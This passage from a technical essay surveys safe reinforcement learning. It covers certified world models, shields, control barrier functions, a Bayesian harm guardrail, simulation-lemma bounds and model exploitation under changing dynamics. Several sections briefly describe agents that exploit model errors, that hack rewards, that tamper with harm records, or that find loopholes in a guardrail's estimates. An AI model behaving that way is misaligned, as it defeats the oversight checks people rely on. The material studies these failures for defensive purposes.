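How hard this is depends on the task. The notification assistant already has such a policy, because it can hold every message. A car on a motorway has no equally simple option, because stopping is itself dangerous. A state can also satisfy every constraint now and still make a violation unavoidable, as when the car is going too fast to brake before the next bend. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore separates the safe set, the states that violate no constraint now, from the feasible set, the states from which a given policy will continue to violate none. A cost function describes the safe set, but the boundary of the feasible set depends on the dynamics, and a model-free learner is given neither beforehand.

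This knowledge can become outdated when other agents change. Suppose engineers have established that a car can safely follow at a certain distance, given how drivers behaved at the time. If those drivers learn that the car always yields and begin to cut in front of it, the policy may no longer be safe, even though the car has not changed. The learner then has to explore again, since, as Guerrier and colleagues point out, an agent in a nonstationary environment has to keep learning. But it now lacks the safe policy that was supposed to protect it while it explored.

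## What does a world model make it possible to verify?

An engineer with a model of the car can calculate beforehand the last point at which it can brake in time for a bend, whereas a model-free learner finds out that it braked too late only by leaving the road. Without a world model, engineers can verify only how an agent's outputs depend on its inputs. They can prove that the notification assistant never sends more than two messages a day, but not that its messages rarely lead people to switch notifications off, because that also depends on the people. A world model links actions to outcomes, so a proof can cover outcomes as well.

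### Guaranteed safe AI as a procedure

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea and proposes a general procedure that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a certificate.

The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set has one member if the modeller knows the odds, and more if the odds are unknown. The safety specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy and model a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no accident occurs. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system passes if the result lies in the range society has agreed to accept. The proof or calculation behind the result is the certificate, which outsiders can check.

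A small example with the notification assistant shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that in the model, each message makes the person switch notifications off with some probability between 0 and 0.1%. The specification requires at least a 90% chance that notifications are still on after 30 days. The policy is a neural network that nobody understands, but it runs inside a program that stops it after two messages a day. It can send at most 60 messages in that time, so the chance that notifications stay on is at least $0.999^{60}$, or about 94.2%. The certificate consists of this calculation and a proof that the program enforces the daily limit.

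The proof requires almost no information about the network. It also holds if the person changes, because the probability can vary from message to message and depend on everything the assistant has done so far, as long as it never exceeds 0.1%.

Realistic proofs are far longer, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking, so people need to understand only the checker, even if an AI system found the proof. They also grade the components by how much safety each would provide. World models range from black-box simulators trained on data, through causal models that experts have audited, to models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics. The weakest verifiers are ad hoc tests. A strong verifier must at least show how much of the state space it has left unchecked when it stops. A single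 system can mix grades, for example by using a strict model of a car's sensors and a looser one of pedestrians.

The proposal assumes that the world is sometimes easier to describe than a good policy for acting in it. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is an empirical question for each domain, and that in some domains it may be easier to extract an understandable policy from a trained network.

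The specification can also be wrong even when the proof is correct. "Notifications are still on" is a proxy for "the assistant does no harm", but a driver distracted by notifications may never turn them off. A proxy that tracks harm in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a capable agent optimizes for it (Goodhart's law).

### Checking one action at a time

Verifying a whole policy in advance requires checking every situation the agent could encounter. Engineers can instead use the world model at run time to check each action just before the agent takes it.

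One tool for this is a shield, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) constructs by solving a game between the agent and its environment. At each step the environment moves and the agent responds, and the agent wins if no unsafe state ever occurs. The solver starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, until there are none left to add. The shield then permits only actions that keep the agent out of this set.

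Suppose a car moves in whole cells along a road that ends at a cliff. At each step it can raise, lower or keep its speed, changing it by at most one, and then it moves as many cells as its new speed. Braking to a halt from speed $v$ takes $v(v-1)/2$ cells. If the car is at speed 5 with 12 cells left and keeps its speed, it will have 7 cells left but need 10 to stop. The shield therefore allows only braking, although the cliff is more than two steps away at the current speed.

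The game needs only a coarse abstraction of the environment, as long as it is conservative, meaning that whatever can happen in reality can also happen in the abstraction. Other drivers count as part of the environment, and the shield has to work against every sequence of moves the abstraction allows them, whatever their motives and whether or not they are learning.

A control barrier function does a similar job for continuous motion. Guerrier and colleagues describe it as a function $h(x)$ of the state that is zero or more exactly where the system is safe. The simplest version of the filter allows only actions that satisfy

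$$\dot h(x) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. The safety margin $h$ can then shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never drops below zero.

For a car that must stay at least 10 metres behind the one in front, $h$ is the gap minus 10. If the car can set its speed $u$ directly and the leader drives at $v$, the gap changes at the rate $v-u$, and the condition becomes $u \le v + \alpha(\text{gap}-10)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and a leader at 20 metres per second, the limit is 30 metres per second at a gap of 30 metres, and 21 at a gap of 12. If the policy outputs a speed of 25 at a gap of 12 metres, the filter lowers it to 21, the nearest permitted speed.

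In this model, the gap changes only as a result of the two cars' speeds. But a driver who cuts in can reduce it from 20 metres to 5 at once, and the car is then in violation even though the filter worked as designed. A shield computed from a game in which other drivers can cut in would prevent this by keeping a longer distance. The guarantee therefore depends on which moves the modeller allowed the other drivers to make.

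Neither filter requires the learner itself to have a world model. A shield can give a model-free learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose and then correct unsafe choices. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works. Designers can therefore use a model for safety while the agent learns to earn reward without one. For physical systems, part of building the filter is automatic. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a framework in which engineers write a model in a formal logic and a tool called ModelPlex derives the run-time check from it.

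A filter that looks only one step ahead is much weaker. It would have let the car keep its speed with 12 cells left. This weakness matters for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that run-time monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees cover one step or a short horizon. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely.

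### A guardrail for when the right model is unknown

A shield starts from one abstraction that someone has judged conservative enough. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead start from many theories of the world, without knowing which is true. Their guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold.

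Averaging over the theories would not give such a bound. Suppose the data leave two theories about whether a message will distract a driver. The first has a weight of 90%, and under it the probability of harm is 0.1%. The second has a weight of 10%, and under it the probability is 20%. The average is 2.1%, so a threshold of 5% would allow the message. If the second theory is true, the real risk is 20%, almost ten times the average.

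The guardrail looks for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. Write $w_t(\tau)$ for the posterior weight of theory $\tau$ after $t$ observations, and $q_t(\tau)$ for the probability of harm that $\tau$ predicts if the agent takes the proposed action in its present situation. The guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $w_t(\tau)\,q_t(\tau)$. In the example the products are 0.0009 and 0.02, so it picks the second theory and rejects the message. When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove that from some time on

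$$q_t(\tau^*) \;\le\; q_t(\tilde\tau),$$

where $\tau^*$ is the true theory. The argument is short. Since $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product, the true theory's predicted harm is at most that of $\tilde\tau$ multiplied by the ratio of their weights, $w_t(\tilde\tau)/w_t(\tau^*)$. With enough independent data the true theory has the largest weight of all, and the ratio is then at most 1.

The result assumes a countable set of distinct theories and a positive prior weight on the true one, which is the grain-of-truth assumption again. It also does not establish how much data is needed, so an engineer cannot tell whether the bound already holds.

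Observations of people who react to the agent are not independent. Bengio and colleagues handle this case by letting each theory be a distribution over whole sequences of observations, which can describe people who learn. The posterior weight of the truth need not approach 1 any more. But with probability at least $1-\delta$, it never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight $w_0(\tau^*)$. The guardrail uses a cutoff $\alpha$ smaller than $\delta\, w_0(\tau^*)$. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. That combined weight is at most 1, so the true theory always stays in the set $\mathcal I^\alpha$ of survivors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, at all times and for all proposed actions,

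$$q_t(\tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal I^\alpha} q_t(\tau).$$

This bound needs no waiting period, but it can require a very small $\alpha$. If 1,024 theories start with equal weight and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005. A single theory with one twenty-thousandth of the total weight can then block an action. For a realistic class of theories, nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory, so the choice of $\alpha$ is a guess.

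Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a task with 1,024 candidate theories, in which an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times. Too large a reward caused an explosion that killed the agent and ended the episode, so safety conflicted with reward. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely intervened and the agent often died. At intermediate values it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment confirms that the bound is cautious, but it doesn't show that searching for a cautious theory is worth the effort. When the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10% risk of death, agents died often even if it used the true theory, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of death.

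A small $\alpha$ also helps when one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when harm is recorded. Their predictions agree as long as the recording works, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps both theories. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

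Computing all this at scale is an unsolved problem. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and the harm. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in those estimates.

### A proof compared with 30,000 trials

Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification whenever the world model is right, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon = 1/10{,}000$ at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the policy is then safe over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps, this is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90.5%.

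Testers could try to certify the same rate without a model by running $n$ independent one-step trials and seeing no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or more, the chance of this result would be at most $0.9999^n$. This drops below 5% at 29,956 trials, so about 30,000 trials without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. A rate of one in a million would require about three million. Testers could also run 30 complete journeys of 1,000 steps each. If none fails, this certifies the 9.5% failure bound per journey directly, and only the journeys have to be independent.

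So far this comparison is too favourable to the model, because the proof contributes no evidence for the figure of 1 in 10,000. If engineers obtain it by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, they need about 30,000 independent observations too. But they can often collect these without danger, by watching other cars drive. They can also reuse the model. A new version of the policy requires a new proof, whereas testers have to start again from zero. (The reuse is sound only if the new policy stays in situations where the model is accurate.)

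A model also lets engineers combine evidence about a system's parts. If a car has two obstacle detectors, each of which fails at most once in 100 cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 10,000. About 370 trials of each detector without a failure establish this at 95% confidence overall, far fewer than testing the two together would require. The reduction depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which fog that blinds both detectors would invalidate.

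Suppose the other drivers change, as in the earlier example of the car that always yields, and start cutting in on 1% of steps. If the car fails in one in 20 of these cases and never otherwise, its failure rate is now 5 in 10,000, five times the certified limit, and the chance of a failure within 1,000 steps is 39%. The 30,000 trials still accurately record how the car did before the drivers changed, but they don't support any claim about how it does now. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a million safe test miles may lose their value as evidence if people get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them. Testers can repeat the trials, but the drivers may change again before the new trials are finished.

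The model-based figure can fail in the same way. If the model describes drivers' average behaviour last year, its error rate is out of date and the proof no longer guarantees safety. If the model instead allows any driver to cut in at any time, provided that at least 15 metres remain, and the proof covers every such case, the proof still holds when drivers cut in ten times as often. Because the 15-metre minimum is an explicit assumption, the car can also check it and react to the first driver who leaves less room. Testers assume that nothing relevant has changed, but they have no comparable list of conditions to monitor.

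### The objection that a proof concerns the model

Critics think this advantage is small in practice. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols and that its strength does not carry over to the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, which ruled out certain bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so verifying the software does not address the other 80%.

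Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the proposal only moves the problem because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. In the notification example, that means showing that the 0.1% figure is accurate.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dickson argues that a verifier would need to simulate a human body over years to decide whether a new virus is harmful. In 2022, the state-of-the-art simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. The verifier would also need to model readers whom nobody can identify in advance to decide whether a chatbot's answer will mislead someone.

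Better prediction would not be enough to verify safety. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that has learned that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions. An engineer who wants to know what happens when visibility deteriorates needs to know the causal relationships, which the correlation does not establish. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, notes that errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or execution, so a system with an accurate predictor can still be unsafe.

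Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that where such plans are possible, accurate models must be possible too. The first point is right, but making assumptions explicit doesn't make them true. The second shows at most that some accurate model could exist. That model might be inside the AI system itself, where no one can read it or run a proof on it.

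Their more practical reply is to make the model conservative. The model lists everything a person might do, and the verifier checks every case. The list can be simple, and it removes the need for a psychological theory that predicts what the person will do. But a conservative model can also rule out useful policies. If any driver may swerve into the car's lane at any moment, no policy that drives on the road will pass. The modeller therefore has to exclude some actions, and each exclusion is a claim about how people behave, though a weaker one than a prediction.

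Another reply is to choose specifications that require little knowledge of people. Dalrymple and colleagues list a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted location. None of these requires simulating a human body. But they also propose bounding the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence, and Dickson's objection applies to that.

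Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in the online discussion of Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another participant replied that this protects the program but doesn't protect the rest of the world from it. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But it can't show that the program's harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server unless it also covers that server. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm is necessarily incomplete. Specifications that require little knowledge are therefore the most feasible, but they leave out most of what people worry about.

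Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a backup if they appear. The backup should rely on weaker assumptions, and it has to bring the system to a safe state, since nobody can just switch off the controller of a moving car. Designers can also certify the system for a short period and renew the certificate only if a new verification succeeds. In the earlier example, a certificate for 100 steps has only a 1% chance of failure. But over ten such periods, the risk adds up to the same 9.5%, unless monitoring catches a failing model in between. Monitoring works only for errors that show up in the observations early enough for the backup to act.

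### Where the work stands in 2026

Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put the proposal into practice, has moved away from the proposal's hardest part. It is a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It set out in 2024 to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

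By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million has moved to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for AI that controls physical systems, citing the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks rather than the critics' objection. That objection is weakest for software, which is itself a system of symbols, so a model of it can be almost exact. Formally verified components also withstood sustained attacks by security testers in an earlier American defence programme, on real systems that included a manned helicopter.

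Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. So far AI is much less reliable at writing these than at finding proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often don't mean what the original meant, so a proof based on one can give false assurance. According to the survey, no existing approach is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with useful work.

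Researchers are still working out how to verify agents in environments that nobody can model by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyze. The agent would measure the error of the simpler version and correct it as the environment changes. Separate projects have demonstrated parts of this, including learned models with a measurable abstraction error.

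## What becomes of the guarantee when the world model is wrong?

An engineer who has measured a model's error still has to work out how that error affects a plan. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, converts a bound on the model's one-step error into a bound on how far the model's estimate of a policy's value can be from the true value.

Suppose a car's world model described traffic exactly until other drivers started to cut in on 1% of steps, which the model treats as impossible. Its forecast of the next state is now off by 0.01 in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The car earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, so the largest possible value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Let $\delta$ be the one-step error, and suppose the model has the rewards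 right. The classical lemma then bounds the gap between a policy's value in the model and its real value by

$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} \;=\; \frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.0001} \;=\; 99 .$$

When no value can exceed 100, a bound of 99 guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to the way the classical proof adds up errors. It counts another $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it keeps counting. They instead followed the share of probability that the model still gets right. This share is at least $1-\delta$ after one step and at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. Summing the discounted remainder gives

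$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} \;=\; 100 - 50.25 \;=\; 49.75 .$$

No better bound is possible from the same information. Suppose the car receives a reward of 1 per step of normal driving, and every cut-in causes a crash, after which it receives nothing. The policy's value is 100 in the model and 50.25 in reality. But if only one cut-in in 20 causes a crash, as in the earlier example, the real value is 95.3. The lemma gives the same bound in both cases because it depends on how often the model is wrong, not on how much the mistakes reduce the policy's value.

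The damage grows quickly with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. With the same one-step error of 0.01, the bounds are:

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

These figures compare the value of a single policy in the model and in the real world. If the agent picks the policy that looks best in the model, its real value can fall short of the best achievable by up to twice the bound, or 99.5 in the middle row.

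The lemma also requires the one-step error to be small in every state and under every policy. Engineers who compare a model with recorded traffic measure its average error in the situations those drivers encountered, but a planner may steer the car into situations that are rare in the recordings.

### When planning selects for errors

A planner makes this worse by comparing many plans. The review *Towards Safe World Models* notes that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true value of 50, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 66. *RENEW* (2026) describes how, in a learned model, the policy finds transitions that the model misestimates and earns returns there that do not carry over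 to the real environment.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give a precise definition of model exploitation. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in reality and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if the policy set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

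Suppose a model of the phone's owner gives every message a 50% chance of being opened, however many the assistant sends. One policy sends one message a day and another sends three, so the model predicts 0.5 and 1.5 opened messages a day. If the owner actually opens only 10% of messages when three arrive each day, the second policy gets 0.3 opened a day, and the model's ranking of the two policies is wrong. Twitter's engineers would have made this mistake with $\kappa = 0$ if people do react to the number of messages. The economist Robert Lucas warned of the same problem in 1976, arguing that a policy rule can work in an estimated model of the economy but fail once people adapt to the rule.

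The definition concerns how the model ranks policies, not how large its errors are. A model that halves the value of every policy is not exploitable because the ranking stays the same, but a model accurate to a tenth of a percent may still rank two policies in the wrong order and so be exploitable.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large policy sets when the numbers of states and actions are finite. A set is large enough if it contains some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all policies sufficiently close to it. Such a set always contains a reversed pair unless the ranking of all the policies is the same in the model as in reality, or all of them have equal value in the model or in reality.

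The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a small change raises the real value but lowers the value in the model, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. To rule out such pairs, the two values must rise fastest in the same direction wherever both have a direction of increase. Since each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends from any small region to the whole policy space, so the two rankings must be identical.

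Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out reversed pairs. But the theorem shows only that such a pair exists, not that a planner will pick the worse policy in it or that the resulting loss will be large. For instance, if the planner chooses among policies whose real value is within one unit of the best, a reversal loses at most one unit.

### The comparison with reward hacking

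The definition copies the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. In their definition, the environment stays the same, but the intended reward function and the one the agent receives rank two policies in opposite orders. On large policy sets, hacking is unavoidable in the same sense that exploitation is.

The theories differ when the designer allows only a finite set of policies, such as the hundred threshold rules for the notification assistant. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, every reward function then has an imperfect but safe substitute. The substitute ranks the policies differently, perhaps by making two of them equal, but never reverses a pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that no such theorem holds for world models. Their counterexample has two states and three policies. Whatever the transitions are, one policy earns the reward at every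 step, one never does, and one does some of the time. Every possible model therefore ranks the three correctly, so there is no imperfect model to serve as the safe substitute.

That counterexample is harmless in itself because no model of that task can be exploited. It takes away one reason for confidence in finite policy sets but doesn't show that they are dangerous. Nobody has yet found a general condition that separates the safe finite cases from the unsafe ones, so a designer choosing among a hundred rules has to compare the model's ranking of them with evidence about their real ranking.

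### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Small reversals may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a relaxed notion. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if there are two policies that reality and the model rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Adding up the two margins shows that the model must then misjudge at least one of the policies by more than $\varepsilon$. If the tight simulation lemma rules out errors that large, it also rules out such reversals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the longest effective horizon at which this works the safe horizon, and it equals

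$$H \;=\; \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}\;.$$

For a one-step error of 0.01 and a tolerance of one unit of reward, the effective horizon is $1 + \sqrt{100} = 11$ steps. With that tolerance, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so looking ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. An effective horizon of 100 steps requires a one-step error of about one in 10,000 in every state.

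The safe horizon is exact for the worst case but often too cautious in other cases. In two small examples with a discount factor of 0.9, the largest reversals that occurred had margins of 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem rules out only reversals with margins above 8.79 and 8.52, respectively.

Short horizons are also a common remedy in practice. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems that simulate only a few steps at a time so that errors cannot build up. But a short horizon can also hide real dangers. With a discount factor of zero, no model is exploitable because transitions do not affect the value, but the notification assistant then sends everything. Even an assistant that looks about 11 steps ahead gives little weight to the chance that this week's messages will lead the person to turn notifications off next month.

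### Why more hypotheses are not a cure

Another response is to enlarge the learner's class of environments until it seems to cover everything. But a guarantee that holds for every environment in a broad class can still give no assurance about an environment just outside it.

Suppose a learner has two actions. Action X always earns 1, action Y always earns 0, and after each step the learner also observes a 0 or a 1. Its model class contains every bandit environment, where the probabilities of the observations depend only on the latest action. One possible policy plays Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and plays X forever after the first deviation.

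This policy does very well in every bandit environment. If Y produces fair coin flips, the pattern continues at each step with probability one half, so the learner plays Y an average of $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ times. In the least favourable bandit environment, the average is about 2.2. Even over a million steps, the policy therefore loses only about two units of reward compared with always playing X.

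If the observations actually alternate, the policy plays Y forever and loses a million units. This environment is deterministic and simple enough for a machine with two internal states to produce.

The designer could add all such finite-state machines to the class, but it would still omit other patterns, such as a sequence with a 1 at each position not divisible by any square number above 1 and a 0 everywhere else. Every finite-state machine gives a long stretch of this sequence a tiny probability, so a policy that fails only on this sequence still has low regret throughout the enlarged class. A bit of noise doesn't necessarily help either, because the policy can instead fail on any sequence that alternates most of the time.

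Nobody would build a learner with such a strange rule, and ordinary bandit algorithms would soon settle on X. But a guarantee is meant to exclude bad behaviour without relying on the designer's good sense, and low regret within the class does not exclude this learner's behaviour.

Even if its world model is wrong, a Bayesian planner never picks an action that does worse than some other action under every possible observation, provided that its hypotheses meet two conditions. At least one must give every sequence of observations a positive probability, and none may let the planner's actions influence later observations. The second condition fails when other agents react to the planner. An action that does worse now could then pay off later, and a wrong hypothesis can make it look worthwhile.

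The realizability assumption failed in this example, so the example is little evidence about whether a learner should have a world model. EXP3, which has no world model and makes no assumptions about the rewards, loses at most about 1,700 units over a million steps here, whether or not the observations alternate.

### What a model-free learner escapes

A model-free learner has no transition model for a planner to exploit, but its designer can still specify the wrong reward. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking in the real environment, by choosing a suitable second reward function. Some cases of reward hacking, however, cannot be rewritten as model exploitation. If the intended reward function rewards holding messages and the actual one rewards sending them, the agent ranks the two backwards, and no error about transitions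 could produce this mistake. Dropping the model therefore removes one source of reversed rankings but leaves reward error, which is the more general source.

Value estimates also contain errors, and picking the action with the highest estimate favours overestimates, as planning does. LinkedIn's second network reduces this bias. The problem is worse when all the data come from another policy, because the network also estimates values for actions that policy never took, and there are no data to correct those estimates.

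Data collected before the world changed cause a further problem. A value estimate combines the consequences of many steps into one number, so when drivers start to cut in, the number does not show which step has changed. With a world model, an agent that has seen a road closure can in principle replan every route through that road, whereas a model-free learner has to revisit the places that lead there, or replay old records of them, before their values change.

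Learned world models do not always deliver this advantage. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), Wan and colleagues tested whether two model-based agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, could apply a reward change seen in one place to states they did not revisit. Both adapted poorly. With a large store of past experience, the agents kept using outdated records, but clearing the store made their networks forget what they had learned about places they no longer visited. The test changed rewards, not dynamics, but the same dilemma arises when other agents change.

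### Experiments with changed dynamics

*Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Parker and colleagues, 2025) compares learning with and without a world model when the environment changes abruptly. In one task, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice and can slip sideways. The chance of slipping was zero at first, rose to 1/2 after 20,000 episodes and to 2/3 after 40,000. The researchers measured regret against the best policy for the current conditions and averaged the results over ten runs.

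The model-free baseline was Q-learning with an exploration bonus, which makes rarely tried actions more attractive and shrinks as the agent tries them. By the time the ice changes, most of the bonus is gone, and the learner tends to keep following its old policy. Its total regret rose from 4,512 at the first change to 7,571 at the second and 8,951 at the end.

Bui and colleagues then added a density estimate, which measures how well each new transition fits the 100 most recent ones. When the fit is poor, the bonus grows and the agent explores again. From the same starting point, regret was 5,126 at the second change and 5,954 at the end. Between the two changes, regret grew by about 610, a fifth of the baseline's increase. The researchers class the new version as model-free because it never plans with the estimate. Still, it adapts faster because the estimate gives it a small part of a world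 model, enough to detect that transitions have changed.

In the main comparison, UCBVI, a fully model-based algorithm that estimates all the transition probabilities and plans with them, had lower regret than both model-free versions. Its lead depended on accurate estimates. In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to the transition estimates of UCBVI and of their own method. At a standard deviation of 0.1, UCBVI fell slightly behind by the end of the run, and at 0.5 it was far behind. Its memory use also grows with the square of the number of states, which rules it out for most realistic tasks.

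In another test, the researchers replaced a one-room map with a two-room map after 25,000 episodes. All the methods, with and without a model, did badly for about 5,000 episodes before recovering. Under a regret bound, this counts as a temporary loss, but 5,000 bad episodes would be far too many for a car among drivers who have changed their habits.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five model-free methods with a planner that uses a learned world model. The agents learned from a fixed set of records and could not experiment. In the first task, an agent had to get from one room to another through a door. With 3 million steps of good data, the model-free methods succeeded in 86% to 100% of trials and the planner in 79.6%. The researchers suggest that the planner gains less from skilled examples because it learns dynamics rather than a policy.

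They then removed every record in which the agent passed through the door. Four of the five model-free methods dropped to between 8% and 26%, and the planner dropped to 34%. The fifth, HILP, stayed at 100%. It learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects how many steps separate them, and then learns to move in any direction within that representation. So how a model-free method represents states can matter more than whether an agent plans.

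The second task tested the methods in new environments. The researchers trained each method on a million random steps from 5, 10, 20 or 40 maze layouts, then tested it on 40 new ones. Only the planner reliably reached its goals, even after training on just five layouts, though every method could reach 100% success on a single fixed maze. This is the clearest evidence in favour of world models here, but the change was an easy one. The agent saw each new maze from above and walls still blocked movement, whereas a driver who has become more aggressive behaves differently but looks the same.

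In a further test, another agent chased the controlled one. The planner kept its world model but reversed its objective to move away from the pursuer's current position, replanning as the pursuer moved. It escaped more effectively than HILP, the only other method that could attempt the task. The pursuer always took the shortest path and never learned, so the planner was not tested against an opponent that adapts. Planning was also about 100 times slower than a typical model-free method, taking 13.4 seconds per episode in the two-room task compared with 0.12 seconds.

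When conditions change gradually, the data a learner keeps can matter as much as the approach it uses. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments in which a vehicle's maximum throttle slowly declined, so that a drifting manoeuvre turned into ordinary parking. A model-based learner that kept all its data did worse and worse because it was still learning from the high-throttle period. Versions that limited their stored data adapted better, with five runs of each. But *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that old data become useful again if old conditions return, as rush-hour traffic does every weekday.

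A learner therefore has to decide when to forget. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model-free method that restarts learning from time to time. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) instead monitors its model's prediction error and discards old records when the error indicates a change. A car with such a model could register the first driver who cuts in as a prediction error, even if no crash follows. A model-free car can monitor its rewards and value estimates, but these change only if the cut-in affects the reward. Neither car would detect a change on roads it no longer uses.

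## Can a guarantee survive when no single model is right?

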